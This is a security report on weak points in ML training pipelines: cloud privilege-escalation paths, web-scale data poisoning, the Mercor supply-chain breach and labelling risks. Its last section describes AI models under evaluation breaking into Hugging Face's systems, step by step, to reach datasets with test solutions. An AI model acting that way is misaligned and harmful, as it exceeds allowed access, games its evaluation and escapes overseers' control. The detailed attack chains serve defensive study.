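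A route much like the analyst's exists on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building machine-learning models. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) described it in January in *Double Agent*. They work for XM Cyber, which sells software for finding attack paths.

Vertex AI can run Ray, a program library that spreads a computation over a cluster of machines, one of which, the head node, coordinates the others. When a customer creates a cluster, Google attaches a service account, the Custom Code Service Agent, to the head node. Shparaga and Hasson started with only the permissions to list clusters and view their details, both of which the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role included. Google's web console still showed them a link to a shell on the head node, where they had root access, the highest level of control over a machine. From there they could request the service agent's token.

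The token let them read and write storage, logs and tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The service agent's role also allowed it to create tokens for other service accounts, which could have given them much more access, but the token's scope blocked this. In the bank graph's terms, a viewer could now effectively write any training data the service agent could change.

They also found a weakness in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. An attacker with permission to update an agent can add code to one of its tools, and the code runs under the platform's default identity for agents the next time someone uses that tool. This gave them access to every chat session and the agents' stored memories, and let them read storage buckets, which hold a customer's files. They didn't need any storage permission to start the attack, because the platform accepted the new code from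 a public bucket in any account.

Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. That answer is easier to defend for Agent Engine, because permission to update an agent is permission to change code, and a careful administrator might expect it to carry some of the agent's powers. An administrator would not expect a role called Viewer to include root access to a machine.

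*Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also concerns Agent Engine. The Hacker News (2026) covered the findings in March. The team built and deployed an agent with a tool that disclosed the credentials of the agent's default identity. With those credentials, they could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download container images from private Google repositories that ordinary customers cannot open.

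The agent's token also had scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. By default, the agent's identity had no permissions in those services, so the token could not open anyone's mail. But if an administrator later granted a permission, perhaps so the agent could schedule meetings, the token's scopes would not restrict its use.

The experiment measured how much damage a malicious agent could do once it was running inside a company. The team deployed its own agent, so the experiment did not show how an outsider would get one in. The agent could have stolen training data but not poisoned it, because the storage permissions allowed only reading. Google also confirmed to Unit 42 that the identity could not alter the images that other customers' agents run on.

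After the report, Google revised its documentation, changed the procedure for deploying agents, and advised customers to replace the default identity with their own service account. In its current documentation, Google confirms much of what both teams found. It warns that service agents on the platform, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, can have read-only access to all stored files and BigQuery data in a project. It also describes permission to create custom training jobs as "highly privileged" because this permission in effect grants editor-level access to storage and BigQuery.

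The default behind the Ray finding has not changed either. Google Cloud states in its guide to custom service accounts that training code runs as the Custom Code Service Agent unless the customer chooses another account. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a custom account is optional for Ray clusters.

It is less clear whether a viewer can still open the shell. Google requires at least the platform's "user" role for connections to a cluster's public address, but its instructions do not specify a role for the head-node shell. A customer can find out most quickly by trying it with a viewer account. Google does not automatically upgrade existing clusters and recommends recreating them at least every 30 days, so a fix to new clusters might not reach older ones that are still running.

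Choosing a custom account adds another access path to check. To attach the account to a Ray cluster, Google Cloud requires a person to hold a permission called "actAs" on it. This permission creates the same kind of shortcut that the data engineer had at the bank. A custom account with few permissions helps only if the bank also controls who can attach more powerful accounts.

### Searching for paths automatically

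An assessor can draw the bank's graph by hand because it has only seven identities. Company systems have hundreds, and thousands of different operations can create an arrow. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023, revised 2026) describes a tool that searches for such paths on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Hu, Khurshid and their colleagues reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations, recorded which ones let one kind of identity or resource obtain permissions from another, and grouped those into 219 templates in five categories.

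| Category | How an identity gains permissions | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | Asks the permission system for more, for example by attaching a policy to itself | 15 |
| Permission delegation | Gets another service to request the grant | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | Joins a group or takes on a role | 6 |
| Code execution | Runs code under another identity | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Creates or resets another identity's credentials | 7 |

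About two-thirds of the templates rely on delegation, where a service with power over permissions acts for the user, much like a confused deputy. A reviewer would have to know each service well to recognise the danger.

TAC's graph has arrows that point from the source of a permission to its recipient, the reverse of the bank's graph above. Some links are open, such as the one from a group to its members, and others are closed but could be opened by somebody with the right permission. In each round the tool copies permissions along the open links:

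A′(v) = A(v) ∪ ⋃ A(u), over all u with an open link to v

Here A(v) is the set of permissions that identity v has so far. The tool repeats this until nothing changes. The untrusted identity can then use any permission it has gained to open a closed link, after which the tool copies permissions again. If the untrusted identity gains the target permission, the tool reports the sequence of steps as an escalation path.

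For the bank's analyst, the search would test for permission to write curated data. The analyst cannot gain this permission through copying alone, but can open a shell. That adds a link from the preparation job to the analyst, so the next round copies the job's write permission to the analyst. The bank could run the same search once for each identity to count how many can effectively write curated data.

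Hu and Khurshid illustrate the method with the 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. In their model, the attacker controls a cloud machine whose role has no access to the stored records but can take on a second role that has access.

They compared TAC with three publicly available tools on 500 synthetic configurations, 31 small ones from a public collection, and two from real companies. Each configuration contained an escalation path, so the test measured how many paths a tool missed.

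| Tool | Missed, synthetic | Missed, public | Missed, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

PMapper follows chains in which users and roles log in as one another, but it does not cover code execution, delegation or credential takeover. It therefore does not cover the shell, the script or the image in the bank's example, which are all forms of code execution. Pacu and Cloudsplaining check configurations against short lists of known patterns. If any of these three tools finds no problem, that is only weak evidence that an identity cannot escalate its privileges.

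The results are less conclusive about TAC itself. It missed none of the cases from real companies, but there were only two. A language model generated the synthetic configurations from documented attack techniques and AWS documentation, and the researchers checked each one by hand. Some of those sources also supplied the templates, so a kind of escalation that nobody had documented would probably be absent from both the tool and the test. The published formula only adds permissions, so somebody has to work out denials and limits beforehand.

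TAC's templates contain only AWS operations, which is the more serious gap for a training pipeline. The data scientist's shortcut depends on an administrator setting in a code repository, which may belong to a different company. An assessor would have to add that arrow by hand.

The second version of TAC is for customers who do not want to show an outside assessor their whole configuration. The customer discloses some identities and can answer or decline questions about their permissions. A model trained by reinforcement learning selects the questions. With at most 100 questions, this version missed 27 per cent of the paths in the synthetic set, and with at most 10 it missed 57 per cent. It found both real paths within 60 questions. That is useful for a first look, but a bank shouldn't be reassured if it finds nothing.

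### How much programs hold that they do not need

Path searches show what an attacker could combine, but not how much access an organisation could remove without harm. That requires knowing what each program actually uses. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, measured this in July for serverless applications, in which a cloud provider runs small functions on demand and each function acts under a role.

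The PrivLess tool reads an application's source code and lists its calls to cloud services. It looks up the permissions each call needs and compares them with those the developers granted. Because the code does not show every permission a function needs, the tool keeps some granted permissions that it cannot match to a call, provided they fit the way the function otherwise uses that service. The sample was 789 AWS applications, containing 1,293 functions, from public GitHub repositories with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

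Of these applications, 47.7 per cent had more permissions than they needed. The median application held nine permissions and needed one. The averages were higher, at about 680 held and 2.4 needed, because of a minority of applications that used wildcards. A developer can write a wildcard, such as an asterisk for every operation of a storage service, and a single wildcard may grant over a hundred permissions. The 184 applications with wildcards held an average of 2,878 permissions each, against 15 for the rest, and accounted for about 98 per cent of all the permissions in the study. The median therefore describes a typical application much better than the average does.

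Shared policies are another cause. In 88.6 per cent of the applications, all functions worked under a single set of permissions. In one of these, a task manager, each of the five functions needed one database permission but had six, so the function for listing tasks could also delete them.

The figures on privilege escalation are less reliable. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report in one place that 21.4 per cent of applications (about 169) held permissions useful for escalation, and in another that 93 did. They also sorted permissions into categories by keyword, which is a rough method. By their analysis only 19 applications needed such permissions, so on either figure many more held them than needed them.

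They also tested whether applications still work after trimming, by deploying five of them with the original and the reduced policies. On AWS, 15 functions worked under both policies, six failed under both, and one worked only under the original. Deployment problems prevented a comparison for the other nine. Across AWS and a local emulator, they attribute only one failure to the trimming, which occurred because PrivLess had overlooked a call made through another company's software. These results are encouraging, but the test was small, and each function had a single well-defined task, whereas a preparation job may do something different at the end of the quarter.

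Public repositories include many demonstrations and hobby projects, whose developers have less to lose than a bank. Data pipelines may be better or worse, but the same habits seem likely to occur in them, because the people who write preparation jobs face the same long lists of operations and are also tempted to use an asterisk to allow them all.

A system with few excess permissions can still have many effective writers. Each shortcut at the bank depends on one or two permissions, and the code-deployment account needs its permission to replace images. A tool like PrivLess would leave that permission in place, so the account could still rewrite the training data. The bank needs both the excess-permission analysis and the path search, but the path search should come first for protecting the curated store.

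### What tighter roles cost a data team

Broad roles persist partly because data scientists often do not know in advance which tables they will need. If they have to request access to each new table and wait for it, they work more slowly, and some will copy data to places where nobody controls access.

Platform limits can make it harder to run work under accounts with few permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Develop an application on the Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, interactive sessions, such as those run from a notebook, support only the default service agent when the Ray cluster is connected by network peering, one way of linking private networks. A team can still submit finished programs to such a cluster under a custom account with fewer permissions. Google Cloud also allows at most 20 custom accounts per project, region and service, which a large department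 could use up if it gave every job its own.

AWS's *Identity and access management*, part of an older white paper, notes that the role behind a data scientist's notebook could also run data-preparation and training jobs. AWS nevertheless recommends a separate role for each, so that people do not end up with the jobs' rights. This mostly adds administrative work, since someone has to create and maintain the extra roles, but data scientists should hardly notice them once they exist.

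Separation of duties makes changes wait for approval. If the bank's team changes the preparation script ten times a month and each approval takes three hours, the changes wait 30 hours in total. Most of that waiting would not delay the model, because the job runs only once a night and any change approved before one in the morning takes effect in that night's run. The same rule would delay a team that tests a new idea every few minutes much more.

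The rule also needs enough people. If one member of a two-person team is on holiday, either work stops or approval becomes a formality. When the job fails at night, the engineer on duty may need to repair it without waiting for a colleague. A common solution is a temporary role that expires after a few hours and alerts a second person when someone uses it. One person can still bypass the rule this way, but it is hard to do so unnoticed.

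Requiring two people helps only if no single identity can fill both positions. The bank's approval rule appears to separate the author of a change from its reviewer, but the data scientist can bypass it as administrator of the repository. An engineer who could reset the reviewer's password could also bypass it. An assessor should therefore search the graph for any identity that can reach both the author's account and the reviewer's.

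Some of the four changes at the bank are much more burdensome than others. Withdrawing the analyst's support role would disrupt nothing, because the analyst no longer does support. Checking signatures on images takes a few days to set up and then a few seconds per release. The data engineer could keep a temporary permission to attach the job's identity for repairs.

Compulsory approval would inconvenience the data scientist most, so the bank should require it for changes to the preparation script and the repository's approval settings, not for every experiment. For experiments, the data scientist can freely change a separate copy of the curated data, with identifying details removed, that the nightly training job never reads.

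## Weak points in data acquisition: web sources, suppliers and labellers

The bank can tighten every role in its pipeline and still train on data that were false before they arrived. Suppose it adds two outside sources to its fraud model: text from merchants' web pages and a purchased dataset of frauds that other banks have confirmed. It also starts asking customers in its app whether a payment was theirs, and it still uses the contract labeller. A scheduled import, which the data engineer maintains, copies the outside material into the raw-events store every night.

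| Route | Who can write | How the writer authenticates | What the bank can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Whoever controls the page at the moment of download | Only by controlling the web address | Whether the page matches an earlier version, if someone recorded one |
| Purchased dataset | The supplier's staff, programs and sources, and anyone with their credentials | Under the supplier's own login rules | Who signed the delivery, and whether it has changed since |
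| Contract labelling | The labeller, and anyone who manages the labeller's account | By logging in to the labelling tool | A sample of labels, if other people repeat the work |
| Customer feedback | Any customer | By logging in to the app | Which account sent the answer, and whether other evidence agrees |

An attacker needs no account at the bank to use the first two routes. The import has permission to write raw events and copies whatever the source delivers, so someone who edits a merchant's page in the afternoon can change what the import writes that night. The log shows a routine run by the right identity, and a search for escalation paths finds nothing, because no identity at the bank has gained a permission. The preparation job could still reject the material, but only if somebody has written a check for it. If the bank accepts everything from a source automatically, weak security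 at the source also leaves the bank's data exposed.

### Web pages that change after collection

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that targeted tampering with publicly available data was cheap. In 2020, Berghoff and colleagues had thought that an attacker might have very little chance of doing this. The 2023 paper studied ten large datasets of images with captions or names attached. Copyright, privacy and storage costs often prevent the publisher of such a dataset from distributing the images, so it publishes an index of web addresses and captions instead. One of these indexes, LAION-5B, has five billion entries. Users download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the publisher collected the addresses.

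If a website owner stops renewing a domain name, anyone can register it and put a different picture at the old address. People who then download the dataset get the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's publisher and its users see different content. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset. An encrypted connection doesn't prevent this, because the new owner of a domain can get a valid certificate for it, as the researchers did for theirs.

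The researchers looked for pictures on expired domains that were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. With $1,000 an attacker could get more:

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Minimum share $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
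| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, since collecting it had taken nearly a year.

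An attack on an old index works only if people still download the pictures it lists. To check this, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single network address requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's pictures on those domains, and if at least half of its requests to the domains were for that dataset. Even by this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they served error messages instead of pictures. They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, where replacing a thousand pictures was often enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image.

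They found no sign that anyone had used the method in a real attack. They checked two of the datasets for domains that had changed both owners and pictures, and the only new owner they found was a speculator showing advertisements.

### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues asked the maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of every picture. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, the function they recommended, produces 256 bits. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A user hashes each downloaded picture and discards it if the result differs from the published hash.

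The maintainers of six of the ten datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, now publish such hashes. The researchers also added an option to check them to img2dataset, the program that sent about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

The hash check also rejects harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who enforced the check would discard the other 1.8 million, probably almost all of them harmless. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small visual changes, would save many of these pictures, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional because many users would rather skip the check and have a more accurate model.

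Publishing hashes also achieves little if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes before the study, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all.

The conference committee that accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no new kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection. The committee has a point about novelty, but an assessor mostly needs to know whether the protection is in use.

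### Edits timed for a snapshot

Many text datasets include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Wikipedia doesn't allow programs to crawl the live site, so developers train on its official snapshots. Editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, so a false statement added at a random time will rarely get into a training set. But if a false edit is live when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even after an editor corrects the article.

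Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict this moment. Wikipedia took its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and its programs worked through the articles in numerical order at a steady speed. If the previous snapshot began at time s and reached an article at time a, and the new one begins at time s′, the program will reach the article at about:

a′ ≈ s′ + (a − s)

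Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. Roughly a third of the edits that editors reversed had stayed up for more than an hour, so an attacker who aimed for the hour before the snapshot would often succeed. The researchers estimated that 6.5 per cent of English articles were open to this attack. Across 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2.

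The researchers estimated these figures from past edits because they thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test. They expect that bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below these totals. But an attacker targeting one subject might need to alter only a few articles, and could try again at the next snapshot.

They proposed that Wikipedia either visit the articles in random order or hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections trusted moderators make in the meantime. A day's delay would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots. A company that trains on a snapshot could apply later corrections itself, because Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit.

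### What a signature on a dataset proves

Buying the data avoids the problem of expired domains, but the buyer then depends on the supplier's access control. The buyer usually can't inspect that access control but can check the delivery.

A hash alone is weak protection if the supplier puts it on the same server as the dataset, because an intruder can replace both. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The supplier uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. The bank uses the matching public key to check the signature against the file it received. If the check succeeds, someone with the supplier's private key signed exactly this file.

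Suppose an intruder at the supplier changes 200 of the 100,000 fraud records on Tuesday. The supplier's export program signs the dataset on Wednesday, and the bank checks the signature on Thursday. The check passes, because the signature proves only where the file came from and that it has not changed since signing. The check would have failed if the intruder had changed the records after the file was signed. A valid signature is therefore no evidence that the records were true when the supplier signed them.

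Signing records earlier gives an intruder fewer chances to alter them. If each contributing bank signs its records when it confirms the frauds, someone who breaks into the supplier cannot alter a record unnoticed. A contributor can still report false frauds, and someone who has stolen a contributor's signing key can still forge records.

A provenance record lists where each part of a dataset came from, who labelled it, which programs processed it and when, ideally with a hash of the data before and after each step. It is most useful after an incident. If the supplier learns in May that one contributor's system was exposed in March, the bank can find the affected rows, remove them and retrain the model. But each entry is only a claim by the person or program that wrote it, and an intruder who controls the export program can write false entries.

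Berghoff and colleagues suggest using data that a trustworthy party has certified. Unlike these techniques, certification adds a judgement about the content, although its value depends on how closely the certifier has examined the data. They consider it safest not to rely on other people's data at all, but concede that this is often not feasible.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers have included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2026 intruders got into its systems through a piece of free software.

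The attack began when a criminal group called TeamPCP put malicious code into Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. The developers of LiteLLM, an open-source Python library that connects applications to AI services, ran Trivy whenever they built a new version. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's two top executives (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three mistakes that allowed the malicious scanner to do damage. The developers had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the build fetched a compromised one. They ran all the build steps in one shared environment, and they kept long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM there, where the scanner could read them.

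On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages. PyPI accepted the files because the credentials were genuine. The upload bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, and LiteLLM's code repository contained no malicious code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

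Accounts differ on how long this lasted. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, and the AI company FutureSearch at 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures probably deserve more weight because it carried out the quarantine, and a company checking whether it was affected should assume the longer period regardless. Some press reports and the first lawsuit against Mercor date the releases to 27 March, but according to Datadog Security Labs, a monitoring company's research team, that is when the same campaign reached another package, telnyx.

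The malicious code spread quickly because many programs install the newest version of a package automatically. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations did so. FutureSearch found that 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe, because it fixes the version of each package.

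Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected specialists in June, confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The access continued for days after PyPI had removed the packages, presumably because removing a package does not cancel the credentials it has already stolen. In a statement on the same day, Mercor (2026) said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that there was no evidence of fraudulent use. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor also described the effect on customers' data as limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

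The larger claims about the breach come from outside Mercor. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The first lawsuit alleged that more than 40,000 people were affected. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the stolen data included recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes what it calls the "speculative claims" in these lawsuits.

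After the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). Google was reportedly assessing its exposure, and Anthropic had not commented publicly at that point. Meta later ended the relationship. Investors seem to have been less worried. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor was in talks at twice its previous valuation.

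All of this concerns the exposure of data. Mercor's letter describes downloads, and neither the claims of Lapsus$ nor the lawsuits, as reported, mention altered training data. That doesn't show that the data are intact. The malicious code collected database passwords and cloud keys, some of which may well have given write access. Mercor was writing to people whose personal details had leaked, so its letter was unlikely to mention altered labels.

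A customer could check part of this without Mercor's help. If it had recorded a hash of each delivery on receipt, it could show that its copies of data delivered before 24 March had not changed. Data that arrived during the intrusion or soon after may have no earlier version to compare with, so the customer would have to ask other specialists to repeat a sample of the work.

LiteLLM has since separated its build steps, begun replacing its long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived tokens and started signing its container images. The signatures will help only if an attacker can't steal the signing key in the same way as the publishing credentials. For users, PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, and a "cooldown" of perhaps three days before installing new releases, which would have been more than enough in this case. The delay works for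 software because many people examine popular packages, and PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM within hours. If a bank is the only buyer of a dataset, waiting three days before training on it will make it no safer unless the bank examines the data itself.

### Labellers and duplicate labels

Access control can at least limit which labels a thief can falsify with a stolen account. The bank can give each labeller a personal account with multi-factor login and have the labelling tool choose the cases. If labellers can pick their own cases, a thief with one account can go through all the disputes at one merchant. If the tool assigns cases at random among twenty labellers, the thief sees only about one in twenty of those disputes.

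Otherwise the bank has to check the labels itself, usually by having a second person label some cases without seeing the first answer. This check can miss falsified labels if the bank looks only at the overall rate of disagreement. Suppose one labeller handles 2,000 disputes a month, a colleague repeats 5 per cent of them, and honest labellers disagree in 4 per cent of cases. The bank would expect four disagreements among the 100 repeated cases. If a thief falsifies 50 labels, the expected number rises to between six and seven, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

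The result is much clearer if the bank sorts the disagreements by merchant. Suppose all 50 false labels concern one merchant with 60 disputes. About three of those disputes are among the repeated cases, and two or three of them will show a disagreement. The bank would normally expect almost none. The sample still has about an 8 per cent chance of containing none of the false labels.

For the most important cases, three people can label independently and the majority decides. If an attacker has stolen one of their accounts and the other two labellers each make a mistake 5 per cent of the time, the false label wins with probability 1 − 0.95², or slightly under 10 per cent. Using three labellers triples the cost, and the vote gives no protection if the attacker has two of the three accounts. The labellers should therefore work for different firms, because an intruder who can reset passwords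 at one supplier may be able to use all of its labellers' accounts.

Labellers can agree on a wrong label, because they may all be following the same bad instructions or looking at the same falsified payment record.

### Feedback from customers

Customers must log in before they can answer the "Was this you?" prompt in the bank's app. Authentication identifies the account but doesn't ensure that the answer is honest. A thief who has taken over a customer's account can confirm the fraudulent payments, and the model may then learn that such payments are legitimate. Many other services are more exposed than a bank because they let people open an account with only an email address or submit ratings without logging in.

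Limiting each account to one answer per payment prevents the crudest abuse but does little to protect the labels for small merchants. If a dishonest shop has 40 genuine customers who answer, 60 accounts held by accomplices form a majority, whereas the same 60 would have little effect among the 100,000 answers for a supermarket chain. The bank could limit how far feedback alone can change the labels for any one merchant, and give less weight to new accounts.

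The bank can also wait a few weeks before using a customer's confirmation of a payment for training, much as Carlini and colleagues proposed holding back Wikipedia's snapshots. A customer whose account was taken over will often notice the missing money and dispute the payment in that time, so many false confirmations will have been corrected. During the delay, the model can't learn about new kinds of fraud from customers' answers, so the bank might delay only confirmations and use reports of fraud at once. An attacker could exploit that too, by reporting honest payments at a competitor's shop as fraudulent.

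## Weak points in data preparation: the programs that process untrusted data

A purchased dataset can harm the bank even if the preparation job rejects every row, because the job has to open the file before it can check the rows. An attacker may have built the file to exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. If the exploit works, the attacker gets the job's permissions, which are far more useful to the attacker than a few false rows.

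Preparation programs attract attackers because they process untrusted files and have valuable access. Some of the many formats they read can do more than hold data. A file can point to other files, and a dataset can come with a loading script or with templates, which are pieces of text containing expressions that the program evaluates. The pickle files in Hawkins's attacks were dangerous in the same way, because they ran commands when a program loaded them. Preparation programs also need credentials for every store they read from or write to, and they run unattended. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, warns that an attacker's commands may appear in the logs as activity by the program's legitimate service account.

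### What a compromised job could change at each step

The bank's preparation job parses incoming files into fields such as amount, time and merchant, then transforms the records, joins them to the labels and writes the result. Code that controls the parsing step can change any field. It can also drop records, which is harder to notice because the job routinely discards malformed ones. If the job normally discards 5,000 payments a day, dropping another 50 raises that number by one per cent.

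The attacker can falsify derived quantities during the transformation. Thieves who test stolen cards often make many small payments in quick succession, so an attacker might make the job record 1 payment in the preceding hour instead of 9, but only for one merchant. The payment amounts and times would still be correct, so an auditor would have to recompute the count to find the error.

At the join, the attacker can change which label goes with which payment without altering any values. Suppose the job swaps the labels of a fraudulent payment and a legitimate one. Comparing the curated store with the label store by reference number exposes both rows, but comparing daily totals does not, because both stores still contain the same number of frauds.

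When the job writes, it can add payments that never happened or overwrite rows from earlier nights, which the bank has already checked and may not check again. If the job also writes the provenance record, it can falsify the record to match.

The bank can catch many of these changes by recomputing a random sample of rows from the raw events and labels, which the job can read but not alter. If an attacker has changed 200 rows in a million, a sample of 10,000 has about an 86 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The bank has to trace sampled curated rows back to events to find invented payments, and sampled events forward to curated rows to find dropped ones. It also needs a different program for the recomputation, because a second copy of the same job would open the same malicious file with the same flaw.

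### The way into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where anyone can publish AI models and datasets. Its programs automatically process uploaded datasets so that visitors can browse and search the rows. In July 2026, an intruder used this dataset-processing service to get into the company's internal systems. OpenAI identified the intruder as a set of its own models under evaluation.

Hugging Face has published two accounts of the intrusion. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, describes two ways in, both of which ran code from a malicious dataset. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed timeline published on 27 July, corrects this. According to its summary, which appears in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intruder first got a worker, one of many identical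 programs that process datasets, to read files for it and only afterwards got one to run code.

Delinea, which sells access-management software, explains both steps in its analysis of the timeline, *Every credential was a read* (2026). A dataset on the site can include settings that specify where the worker should find the dataset's parts. The intruder began by entering network addresses there, including that of the cloud metadata service. The worker rejected them all because it fetched only from an approved list of addresses.

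The intruder then switched to HDF5, a file format for large arrays of numbers. A normal feature of the format lets an HDF5 file take its raw values from another file, and the intruder's files pointed to files on the worker's own disk. The approved list covered network addresses but not local files, so the worker read them and returned their contents. These included the worker's source code, which showed how it turned settings into actions, and its environment variables, which contained Amazon cloud keys and the password of an internal database.

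With that knowledge, the intruder put a template into a settings field that should have held a number. The worker evaluated the template, and the intruder's code ran inside Hugging Face's production systems.

### From one worker to most of the clusters

The workers run under Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over a cluster of machines. Hugging Face has several such clusters. Each worker runs in a container, which separates it from other programs on the same machine.

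By 10:10 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the intruder was reading the token of the worker's service account. Kubernetes puts such a token into every container by default. The intruder then got the credentials of the machine the worker ran on from the metadata service. These had considerably more permissions than the worker's own and let the intruder log in to the cluster as that machine.

The intruder used the machine's identity to request tokens for the storage driver, a program that attaches disks to containers. The driver's role allowed it to create containers anywhere in the cluster, and no rule rejected containers with special privileges. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the intruder created a privileged container at 19:53 that could reach the machine's entire disk. That gave the intruder root access, and it went on to spread to eleven machines.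 Six minutes after getting root, it logged in to the internal database with the password from the worker's environment variables.

Between 20:23 and 21:32, the intruder read the cluster's secret objects, where Kubernetes keeps credentials for programs. One held 136 keys. Delinea quotes Hugging Face's judgement that everything the intruder did later that day and the next followed from it.

One key let new devices join the company's private network, and the intruder used it for 181 registrations. Another credential belonged to an internal connector, a service that provides access to several clusters from one place. Hugging Face had used a single connector account for all these clusters and had wrongly put it in the group with full administrator rights. At 22:43 the intruder became administrator of two clusters within one second, and it reached most of the others that accepted the account.

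The object also gave the intruder, directly or indirectly, a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens and write access to internal code repositories. With the key, the intruder could issue valid tokens of its own, but Hugging Face saw it use these only to read the company's own private datasets. The write access came through a compromised app, and the intruder used it to propose a code change to test how the company's automatic build system would react.

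Delinea rightly stresses that the intruder never had to defeat a login, because it found each credential somewhere it already had access to. The attack chain also needed a worker that evaluated untrusted templates and a storage driver that could create almost any container, and better storage of credentials would have fixed neither. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* makes a similar point to Delinea's about the techniques, all of which security testers had known for years.

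### What the intruder reached and what stopped it

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from 9 to 13 July (17,613 according to an animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*). This total makes the intrusion look bigger than it was because it includes two days of preparation, mostly outside Hugging Face's systems, and many failed attempts. Delinea attributes only 271 actions to the three phases in which the intruder moved through the internal network.

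The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggest they held solutions to the kind of test the models were taking. The intruder also read technical records of searches on the dataset server. noze adds that the intruder did not write to the internal database, and that network logs rule out a bulk copy of it.

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on its site. Its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes, and a review of the code repositories found no unauthorised changes.

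Citing OpenAI's own report, published in August, Avcioglu (2026) writes in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the models ran code on 41 dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. This is compatible with Hugging Face's account if the code was the company's own, because its count of five datasets covers only customer content.

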